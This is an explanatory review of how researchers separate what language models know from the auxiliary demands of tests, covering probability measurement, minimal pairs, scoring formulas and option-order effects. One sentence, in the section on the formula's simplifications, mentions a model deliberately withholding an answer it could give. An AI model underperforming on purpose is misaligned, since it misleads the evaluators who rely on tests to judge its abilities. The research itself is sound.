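# Separating what a language model knows from the skills it needs to show it

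## Why a failed test may not show a missing concept

Researchers learn what a language model knows mostly by testing it. To pass a test of one concept, the model must also understand the question, work out what kind of answer the tester wants, and write that answer in a form the scorer accepts. A wrong answer can therefore come from a missing concept or from trouble with one of these other steps. Psychologists who test infants and animals have argued over the same problem for decades.

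In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, a definition of the belief that countries should run their foreign relations alone, without consulting others, and asked for the word. The right word was "unilateralism", but the model answered "isolationism" all 21 times. The model may have no concept of unilateralism, or it may have the concept but the definition failed to bring out the name. When the researchers offered four words to choose from, the model picked "unilateralism" in all four orderings of the options. When they told it that the word begins with u, it produced the word in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with none in 20 without the letter and none with a wrong letter.

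Xia and colleagues call this episode unusually clean. Their controls don't establish whether the letter helped the model retrieve a stored word or only search among words that fit. Either way, the model could match the word to its definition, though its 21 wrong answers had seemed to show that it couldn't.

### How a language model produces an answer

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the picking usually involves chance, the same prompt (the text the user supplies) can yield different answers. Xia and colleagues therefore made 21 attempts, one that took the most probable token at every step and 20 that drew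 at random.

A researcher can also read a model's probabilities without having it write anything. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave models short stories that stopped partway through a sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the", and compared the probability of "box" with that of "basket". The probabilities hold more information than any single written answer. If the right answer has a probability of 2% and its closest rival 1%, the model passes the comparison but writes the right answer only about once in fifty tries. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, give this as one reason why a model may fail to write the answer its probabilities favour.

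Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions. To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers, called internal states, which researchers can record and alter. Developers also train many recent models to write out intermediate steps, often called thinking, before they answer. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token it predicts, and written steps let later predictions build on earlier ones.

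### What it means to have a concept

As a working definition, a model has a concept if it can tell instances from non-instances, apply the concept to new cases, and draw the inferences that follow from it. For example, a model that has the concept of unilateralism can distinguish it from isolationism, recognise it in an invented treaty dispute, and infer that the government did not wait for its allies' consent.

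Requiring a model to handle new cases excludes memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, imagine a model that does sums from a giant table of memorised problems. They argue that it is not competent at addition because the table is useless for sums it does not contain. For inferences, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on language tests, notes that a model may judge it plausible that a person is breathing but not that a dentist is. Supplying the fact that a dentist is a person did not remove the inconsistency, so failure to recall that fact is a poor explanation. Philosophers dispute the whole definition because it lists what a concept enables but leaves open whether the concept is anything beyond those abilities.

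### From the concept to the score

The target concept is the knowledge that the testers want to detect, and anything else the test requires is an auxiliary demand. For the unilateralism item, the model had to read the definition, understand that the testers wanted a single word, recall the word and write it down. Other tests also require intermediate steps, such as counting or calculating. A person or program then has to score the answer. A failure at any of these steps produces the same score of zero.

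A model can fail a test because of errors in the scoring. Xia and colleagues used a language model to decide which answers to accept and whether each definition fitted only one word. When three graduate annotators checked 210 items, their majority agreed with the judging model 92 to 96% of the time on most kinds of decision, but only 66% of the time on whether a definition fitted only one word. If a definition fits two words, a sensible answer can be marked wrong.

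A small formula makes the problem exact. Let c be the chance that the concept is present, d the chance that the model meets all the auxiliary demands, and g the guessing rate, the chance of a right answer by luck. Then

P(correct) = c·d + (1 − c·d)·g

If the model has the concept and nothing else goes wrong, it answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses, and the guess is right with probability g, which is close to 0 for an open question and 0.25 for a forced choice among four options.

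Suppose that c is 0.8, so that before the test the concept is probably there, and that g is 0. The chance of a failure is 1 − c·d, and the chance of a failure with the concept absent is 1 − c. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the probability that the concept is absent, given a failure:

P(absent | failure) = (1 − c) / (1 − c·d)

With d = 0.6, the probability that the concept is missing is 0.2/0.52, or 38%, so the model probably has the concept even though it failed. With d = 0.95, the probability is 0.2/0.24, or 83%. The same wrong answer from the same model therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on how demanding the test was in ways unrelated to the concept. Small weaknesses also add up. If each of six steps needed to show the concept succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, d falls to about 0.74, and the probability that the concept is missing after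 a failure is 49%.

One score cannot separate c from d. With no guessing, a score of 48% fits c = 0.8 and d = 0.6, c = 0.6 and d = 0.8, or a flawless test of a concept that is present 48% of the time. After a correction for guessing, the score gives only the product, c·d = (score − g)/(1 − g). The correction can be large. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the English part of GlobalPIQA, a common-sense test with 103 four-choice items and 100 two-choice items. The two sets carry equal weight, so blind guessing earns 37.5 points on average, and a score of 40 corresponds to a c·d of just 0.04.

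A second test of the same concept with lighter demands helps. The ratio of the two corrected scores equals the ratio of the two values of d, and the higher corrected score is a lower limit for c, because d cannot exceed 1. Researchers call the difference between the two scores the demand gap. These inferences assume that the lighter test still measures the same concept and does not give away the answer in some other way.

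The formula makes some important simplifications. It assumes that the concept is either present or absent and that c and d are independent, but Hu and Frank found that weaker models lose more to auxiliary demands than stronger ones do. It also assumes that every failure is a blind guess. The twenty-one repetitions of "isolationism" were not blind guesses, and a strong preference for a wrong answer can push a score below the guessing rate. The formula also doesn't cover a model that deliberately withholds an answer it could give.

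Auxiliary demands are different from difficulty. Hu and Frank explain the difference with a test of arithmetic. Larger numbers or a wider range of operations make the test harder, but a failure is still a failure of arithmetic. Putting the same sums into word problems or pictures changes the auxiliary demands without making the arithmetic harder. A story about familiar objects may even make a sum easier to solve. Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on the concept being tested. Understanding a word problem is auxiliary in a test of addition but not in a test of reading.

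### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the standard terms for this idea: competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with native English speakers who accidentally say "swimmed" or lose their way in a sentence with several nested clauses. They know how to conjugate the verb and how clauses fit together, but their attention lapses or they reach the limits of their memory. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

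Developmental psychologists design experiments to separate what infants know from the skills they need to show it. A baby who drops a toy may not know that things fall, or may just have poor control of its hands. Experimenters therefore measured how long infants looked at objects that rested on a surface and at objects that floated without support, and the infants looked longer at the floating ones. A child may also fail a task because it combines two demands that the child can meet separately. Young infants can keep a hidden object in mind and can plan how to get hold of a visible one, but they don't search for hidden objects. Infancy researchers eventually agreed that remembering the object and planning the action at the same time is too much for them.

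The best-known dispute of this sort concerns false beliefs. In the early 1980s, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story in which Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother then moves it to a green one. They asked the children where Maxi would look for it. According to the summary in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Some psychologists conclude that young children do not yet understand that a belief can be false. Others think they do understand this but cannot hold back the first answer that comes to mind, which is where the chocolate really is.

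Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) tried to settle the matter by making the task less demanding in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*. In their story, Emma leaves an apple in one of two containers and her brother takes it away, so the toddlers don't know its real location and can't blurt it out. During the story, the experimenters also asked two practice questions, such as where Emma's ball was, and the toddlers answered each by pointing to one of two pictures. Of 32 toddlers, 25 pointed to the container where Emma would expect her apple. When the practice pages showed one picture instead of two, only 19 of another 32 toddlers pointed to that container, which is no better than chance.

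In *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017) replied by pointing to another experiment by Setoh and colleagues, in which toddlers had the same practice before a standard version of the test and still scored below chance. If the practice removes a real obstacle, it should have helped there too. The critics added that Setoh and colleagues would have counted any result of that experiment as support. They also suggested that practice with "where" questions may simply prompt a toddler to point to the last place the apple had been, which gives the right answer without any thought about what Emma believes. This last objection is more damaging than the others, because it applies to any attempt to make a test fairer.

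Later work has not settled the dispute. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 230 children aged three to six, in which the younger ones passed as often as the older ones once the task no longer required them to set aside what they knew. Yet *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* (Pesch, Semenov and Carlson, 2020) discusses findings that point the other way. Four- and five-year-olds, who usually pass the standard test, fail modified versions of it and even versions in which the character's belief is true.

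Tracking where people look, instead of asking them questions, removes one demand but produces responses that are harder to interpret. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) recorded where people look when they expect someone to act. The looks of 703 adults differed depending on whether the person on screen knew something relevant, but those of 521 toddlers did not. The researchers leave open whether the toddlers lacked the competence or could not show it. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) also note in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that a longer look may mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, which weakens the gravity result as well.

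### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Firestone applied the developmental psychologists' method to machines, mainly to programs that label images. He recommended limiting machines as people are limited, limiting people as machines are limited, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. In one of his cases, programs give patterns of visual noise the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". The programs must choose from a fixed list of labels, so they cannot answer "grey bars on a swirl". When experimenters made people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

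Fair testing can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees cannot form the sounds of English, so researchers raised one of them, Nim, with American Sign Language. He learned some signs but never the grammar. Firestone gives a similar example from machines, in which nine image networks learned to judge whether two shapes touch but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. He considered other explanations for the failure, including limited sharpness of vision and restricted labels, and found that none applied. In the formula's terms, he argued that d was close to 1, and a failure is not much evidence about c unless d is close to 1.

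Researchers have since given the false-belief test to language models, and failures are ambiguous there too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example by Tomer Ullman from 2023. A character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly predicted the character's false belief about what was inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, the model did not change its prediction. The model may not have really understood belief, or it may have failed to connect "transparent" with being able to see what is inside, a connection that a program trained only on text has never made by looking.

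Wording alone can change such scores. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on 192 versions of the story, in which the last sentence used either "thinks the book is in the" or "goes to get the book from the". The word "thinks" raised scores when the character's belief was false and lowered them when it was true. English speakers tend to say "thinks" when they doubt the belief they are reporting, so the word seems to push models towards an answer that makes the belief false, whatever the story says. A researcher who used only "thinks" would have overrated these models' ability on false beliefs and underrated it on true ones. Models now solve the classic tasks, and *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how they do it.

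### Auxiliary oversight

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, *Computational Linguistics*, March 2026) defines auxiliary oversight as the tendency to overlook that a model may have failed a test for reasons other than lacking the competence. They see behind it a habit of readily inferring incompetence from a language model's failure but seldom inferring competence from its success. Psychologists, by comparison, are wary of crediting people with too much after a success and with too little after a failure. The article also describes a related bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is the tendency to dismiss a competence because it works differently from the human one.

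Their 2024 preprint defined competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions". The journal version replaced "ideal" with "fair", because ideal conditions would include a lucky test in which the right answers happen to be common tokens. Conditions are fair when no auxiliary factor gets in the way, so the definition is only as good as one's account of which factors are auxiliary. They count a task demand as auxiliary only if it actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the competence being tested. A failure therefore can't be excused by assuming that some unnamed demand caused it.

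Auxiliary task demands, meaning the skills a test requires besides the concept it measures, are a familiar reason a model may fail. One comparison tested people and models on verbs separated from their subjects by nested clauses. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models matched or beat the human scores.

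A test-time computational bottleneck, by contrast, limits how much computation the model can spend on the task itself, without adding another task. A pupil may similarly fail a sum in their head but solve it on paper. Millière and Rathkopf demonstrate this with an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation any number of times before it answers, without writing anything down. They gave it a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks into jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to predict the missing word for what was too big. With the model and question unchanged, "jars" had the higher probability after a few rounds of computation, but the correct answer, "glow sticks", had the higher probability after more rounds.

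Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a model disrupts another that would have given the right answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues found evidence of this in networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A network had already formed a general method while memorised answers still interfered with its results on new sums. Its results improved once further training had removed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf reject the objection that a method so easily disturbed is merely a fragile competence, because the method exists as a separate mechanism that researchers can isolate. Their reply is convincing for modular addition, where researchers did isolate it, but when a large model fails an ordinary test, interference remains a guess until someone finds the mechanism.

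## Measuring probabilities instead of asking questions

Some auxiliary demands come from the question itself. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model needs to know English grammar, but also what "grammatical" means and that the tester expects a yes or a no. Researchers can avoid these demands by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to given texts instead of asking it a question. This method, called direct probability measurement, is close to the task that developers train language models to do.

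### Scoring a minimal pair

The usual materials are minimal pairs, texts that differ only in the feature under test. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A program runs each sentence through the model and records how probable the model found each token, given the tokens before it. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole sentence. Because such products are tiny, programs add up the logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

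| Token | Probability with "has" | Logarithm | Probability with "have" | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| child | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| has / have | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.0005 | −7.60 |
| studied | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.003 | −5.81 |
| . | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Sum | | −21.64 | | −24.92 |

The sum closer to zero belongs to the more probable sentence, so this model passes. The difference of 3.28 means the model assigns the grammatical sentence about 27 times the probability of the other. "Every" and "child" add the same amount to both sums and cancel out. The words after the verb affect the difference, and here "studied" narrows it a little. Some researchers report the same sums with the sign reversed and call them surprisal.

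### Forced choice by probability

The same arithmetic can score a multiple-choice test. A program places each answer after the question, adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, and takes the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. This is a forced choice, since the model can't give an answer outside the list. Asking the model for the letter of an answer is also a forced choice, but it requires the model to match letters to answers as well.

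Answers of different lengths need a correction. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to score lower whatever their content. Suppose that each token has a probability of 0.1 in a two-token answer and 0.3 in a four-token answer. The total log probabilities are −4.61 and −4.82, so the short answer scores higher. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −2.30 and −1.20, which reverses the ranking. Hu and Frank used this average for problems whose answers were sums of money, such as "$10.00" and "$1.50". But averaging can favour long answers too much, because the last tokens of a long name are almost certain given the first ones.

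Different wordings of an answer also compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The listed answers are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list, and leave less for "whirlpool bath" than for "puddle". When the researchers asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for the most populous nation in North America, "USA" had a higher probability than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." had a lower one.

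To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:".

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral phrase)

The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral phrase, while "puddle" has 0.0005 and 0.00005. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but its ratio is only 10, compared with 200 for "whirlpool bath".

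The choice of formula made a large difference to the scores of the biggest GPT-3 model:

| Test | Total probability | Average per token | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
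| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction raised the OpenBookQA score by 25 points with no change to the model or the questions, but on HellaSwag it produced a score 24 points below that of plain averaging. Researchers therefore need to choose the formula before they see the scores, or they can pick whichever one gives the model the highest score.

Holtzman and colleagues checked their explanation on COPA, which asks, for example, whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. They reversed the calculation and measured how probable "the bar closed" was after each reason. The scored text was then the same in both cases, so no wording could compete with another, and every scoring method did well. *Surface Form Competition* may still overstate how often competition between wordings decides the outcome. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer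 Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that unlisted wordings can't change the result if their combined probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers. If those answers have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20 and all unlisted texts share 0.25, the first answer would win even if the second received all of the 0.25.

### Asking a model about its own predictions

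Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with metalinguistic prompts, which ask a model to judge or describe language. They used six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and wrote three prompts for each task. In one task the models predicted the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" in a sentence about butterflies. A model that could report its predictions perfectly would give "wings" the same probability whether it saw only the unfinished sentence or first saw the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" The models usually gave the right word a higher probability without the question.

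The other tasks were to choose the more plausible ending of a sentence (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), to judge the grammar of sentences one at a time, and to compare the two sentences of a minimal pair. Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly every case. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words best after an instruction, and two of the OpenAI models, which did relatively well on the archer task when asked. The less a prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones. Models that could do the grammar task at all were more accurate when they saw both sentences together.

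Hu and Levy conclude that failing a metalinguistic prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They also suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to texts, and its performance in its replies to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that this distinction doesn't apply to language models, because a person can recover from a mistake in grammar with more time but a model can't, so its errors are errors of competence. Hu and Levy reply that worked examples in the prompt, or written reasoning steps, do correct some errors. That is a good answer to Katzir, but it doesn't establish that competence lies in the probabilities. The experiments, which used three wordings per task and no worked examples, show only that the two measures differ and that direct probability measurement usually scored higher.

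### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They tested each model ten times on each of 80 sentences, which covered eight features of English grammar. Half the sentences were ungrammatical. One of these read "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman was ...", which lacks a verb for "the athlete".

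The models were right 59%, 56% and 57% of the time. They said yes to about three quarters of the questions, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They also changed their answers when asked the same question again. Eighty native speakers did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models had not learned the rules. They argued that tiredness and distraction can't excuse a model's errors as they can a person's. The inconsistency is weaker evidence than the errors, because the models ran on default settings and random token sampling may explain part of it. But the bias towards yes grew stronger when the researchers counted only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence.

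Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) by measuring probabilities directly. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant feature and compared the probabilities of the two. The two models, davinci2 and davinci3, scored at or near 100% on every feature except nested clauses like those in the trophy sentence, where people had managed only 47%. The difference in surprisal between the paired sentences also predicted people's judgements, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67. The less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the more likely people were to accept it.

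They also questioned the answer key. It counted "themselves" as an error when it referred to one person, although many English speakers use it that way, and it marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong, although 43% of participants accepted them. Finally, they noted that people had pressed one of two keys while the models had answered freely. When they gave the models the instructions that people had seen, davinci2 and davinci3 remained near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people. The two older models therefore showed a very large demand gap, since they nearly always preferred the grammatical sentence of a pair but could hardly answer a question about it.

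In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that Hu and colleagues had used a different test from theirs. They said that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, and that people can tell which without seeing a corrected version beside it. If probability reflects grammaticality, they argued, some cut-off should separate the good sentences from the bad. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same as the models' answers had scored. They also objected to comparing people's judgements with models' probabilities, and to some of the scoring. For example, when one model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu and colleagues accepted the final C as the code for "correct".

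Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a cut-off should fail even for a model that knows the grammar. They treat a sentence as the product of a message that someone wants to express and a process that usually expresses it correctly but sometimes makes an error. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the small chance of an error, and K the number of different errors that could occur. Then, approximately,

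P(grammatical sentence) = P(m) · (1 − ε)

P(same sentence with one error) = P(m) · (1 − ε) · ε/K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The message cancels out, so within a well-matched pair the grammatical sentence should be more probable however strange its message is. The messages of unrelated sentences don't cancel. Suppose K/ε is 1,000 and one message is 100,000 times as common as another. Then the common message with an error is still 100 times as probable as the rare message without one. The researchers found a small case of this in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. People seldom write about several moons, and the model gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

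The team tested the theory on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. As the theory predicts, the two sentences in a pair tended to be probable or improbable together. When the team compared English sentences across pairs, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Within matched pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Matching therefore seems to have a real but modest advantage over the best corrected score. The theory also predicts that models' preferences will agree less with people's when the pairs are less well matched. This held in English but not clearly in Chinese.

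The theory answers the objection about the cut-off, because a model that knew the grammar perfectly would fail in the same way. It doesn't show that a model can judge a single sentence as people do, which Dentella and colleagues had set out to test. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey of the field, holds that their negative results must be strongly qualified in light of the results from minimal pairs. The same team later tested larger models in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024) and concluded that size helps but that the models still fell short of people.

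### Which models the demands hurt most

Hu and Frank's finding that weaker models lose more to auxiliary demands comes from tests of 13 base models from five families. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each of four tasks came in a version with higher demands and one with lower demands:

| Task | Higher demands | Lower demands | Does the gap depend on size? |
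|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | Write the digits | Choose from listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Solve a problem with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose between the right and the tempting answer | Not significantly |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Measure the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Say which of two is more correct | Compare their probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

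Here p is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if model size made no difference. In the three tasks with a clear result, the demand gap shrank as models grew. It also shrank during training. The researchers tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training, on the digit patterns and on word prediction. In both tasks the ability appeared earlier in the less demanding version, so a researcher who used only the more demanding version would have concluded that it emerged later than it did.

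The evidence is weaker for some tasks than for others. In one of the tempting problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they gave even higher probabilities to odd answers that were not among the options. Their success in the forced choice is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. Guessing is also more likely to succeed in the forced choice, so guessing alone produces a gap in weak models. The grammar task avoids this problem because both versions have two options, but its result only just reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The gap also stayed fairly flat across model sizes in two of the five families, Pythia and OLMo, which did little better than chance at every size when asked about grammar.

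These models are all outdated now, and the gap has reversed in larger ones. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs, using eight different prompts. Models below 70 billion parameters still did better with direct measurement, but those with 70 billion or more did better when asked. Jennifer Hu is also an author of most of the work in favour of direct measurement, so this finding doesn't come from opponents of that method.

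Song and colleagues also found that the two methods disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then tested whether models draw on their own probabilities when they answer by comparing near-identical models, such as two copies trained from different random starting points. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the other model's. They found no sign of this. They conclude that the knowledge behind the answers is real but distinct from the knowledge behind the probabilities. If so, measuring probabilities tests different knowledge rather than the same knowledge with fewer obstacles, and a low score on one method does not show how the model would score on the other.

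Lower demands don't always raise scores either. Trott and colleagues tested models on false-belief stories by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the possible locations of an object, so the models had no question to interpret. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The average model chose the right location 56% of the time and the best 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people. Auxiliary demands are a less likely explanation for this shortfall than for a wrong answer to a question, though most of the models were small and accuracy rose with size.

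### Where probabilities mislead

Direct measurement works best when two texts carry the same message and only one is well formed. It works less well for testing what a sentence implies. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) studied scalar inference, the step from "John ate some cookies" to the conclusion that he did not eat them all. It used 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences for each pair. In the direct test, a model passed if, after "The movie is good", it gave "The movie is not excellent" a higher probability than "The movie is excellent". In the other tests, Cho asked the model whether it could draw the conclusion.

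Measuring probabilities directly was less accurate than asking the models in nearly all conditions for both model families, Flan-T5 and Qwen2. The Qwen2 models scored very low on the direct test and sometimes close to 100% when asked to choose between the two conclusions. Results from the methods were only weakly correlated, with most correlations between 0.10 and 0.25.

The direct test measures what people tend to write next as well as what they would infer. "The movie is not excellent" is a longer text with the opposite message, and someone who has just called a film good may well go on to call it excellent. The high scores for asking are doubtful too. In Cho's prompts the expected conclusion is option 1, so a model that habitually answers "1" would also score well, whereas Hu and Levy averaged over both orders. People also draw the inference far more readily for some words than for others.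 They usually take "some" to mean "not all", but less often take "warm" to mean "not hot", so a model that always draws the inference scores 100% without behaving like a person.

The text that comes before a passage also affects its probability. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had an 8-billion-parameter model write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then measured the probabilities of the same words after a reworded request for the poem and after a request to rate it. The reworded request changed a word's probability by 0.010 on average, and the request for a rating changed it by 0.034. With more prompts, the ratio between these two shifts fell to about 1.8, but the effect appeared in all five models they tested. Both texts in a minimal pair follow the same words, so some of this shift should cancel out, but scores from tests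 with different introductions are not directly comparable. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, conclude that whether surprisal is a suitable measure depends on the task and needs evidence each time.

Post-training also complicates this method, because the theory of messages and errors assumes that a model's probabilities roughly follow what people write, and post-training pushes them towards the replies developers want. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested only base models, as did Hu and Frank, so their results may not carry over to the assistants people use. If a model thinks before it answers, measuring the probability of an answer placed straight after the question also leaves out the intermediate steps.

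Researchers often can't measure a model's probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped giving users the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Song and colleagues restricted their study to open models because most commercial ones don't reveal the numbers they needed. Researchers who study those commercial models mostly have to rely on the models' written answers.

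## How the answer format changes the score

For a written answer to get credit, the model has to finish within a length limit, and a program has to find the answer in the text, put it into a standard form and match it to the answer key. The program's rules alone can change a score considerably.

In one test, a model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "NRDN". Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave this test to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and told it to introduce its answer with the words "The final answer is". Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, later rescored one set of their recorded outputs. A strict rule, which accepted only four unbroken letters after "answer is", gave a score of 35%. Looser rules, which also accepted answers such as "AAA R" and "e-S-S-E", gave 61% on the same outputs. Tam and colleagues had used a second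 language model to pick out the answers, which gave 57%.

### Matching letters to options

Lettered multiple choice is easy to mark because the program has to read only one letter, but the letter adds an auxiliary demand. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with yellow as option A. The model has to work out both that the answer is yellow and that yellow goes with A. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this matching of options to letters "symbol binding". They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it chose A, pizza. When they swapped pizza and French beans, it still chose A, which was now French beans.

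Researchers measured symbol binding by putting the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and counting how often the model picked its most frequent choice. A model that picks the same option whatever the order scores 100%, even if that option is wrong, while one that always answers A scores 25%. GPT-2 scored close to 25% on a sample of science questions. The largest versions of Codex and InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, scored about twice as high as GPT-3.

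The researchers then compared letters with the older method of scoring each option's text by its probability. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, the best text score and the letter score for each model were:

| Model | Scoring the option text | Choosing a letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

Codex scored twice as high as GPT-3 with option letters as answers, but only eight points higher with the text of the options as answers. Codex was GPT-3 trained further on computer code, so it had little chance to learn more science. Much of its lead with letters probably came from handling the format better.

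### Rotating the options

A model can also favour a position, especially when it is unsure of the answer. To check for this, researchers rotate the options so that each one appears once under every letter. Park and Lee (2026) prove in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that the unevenness of a model's answers across the letters, measured over all the rotations, is the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew is how unevenly its answers are spread across the letters on those questions. A question on which the model always chooses the same option adds no unevenness, because its answers fall once on each letter.

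Suppose one model changes its choice on 60% of questions when the options are reordered, and answers A 35% of the time on those questions. Another changes its choice on only 20%, but answers A 55% of the time on those. If both answer A 25% of the time on the remaining questions, each answers A 31% of the time overall. Counting how often they answer A therefore can't distinguish them, although order affects three times as many questions for the first model.

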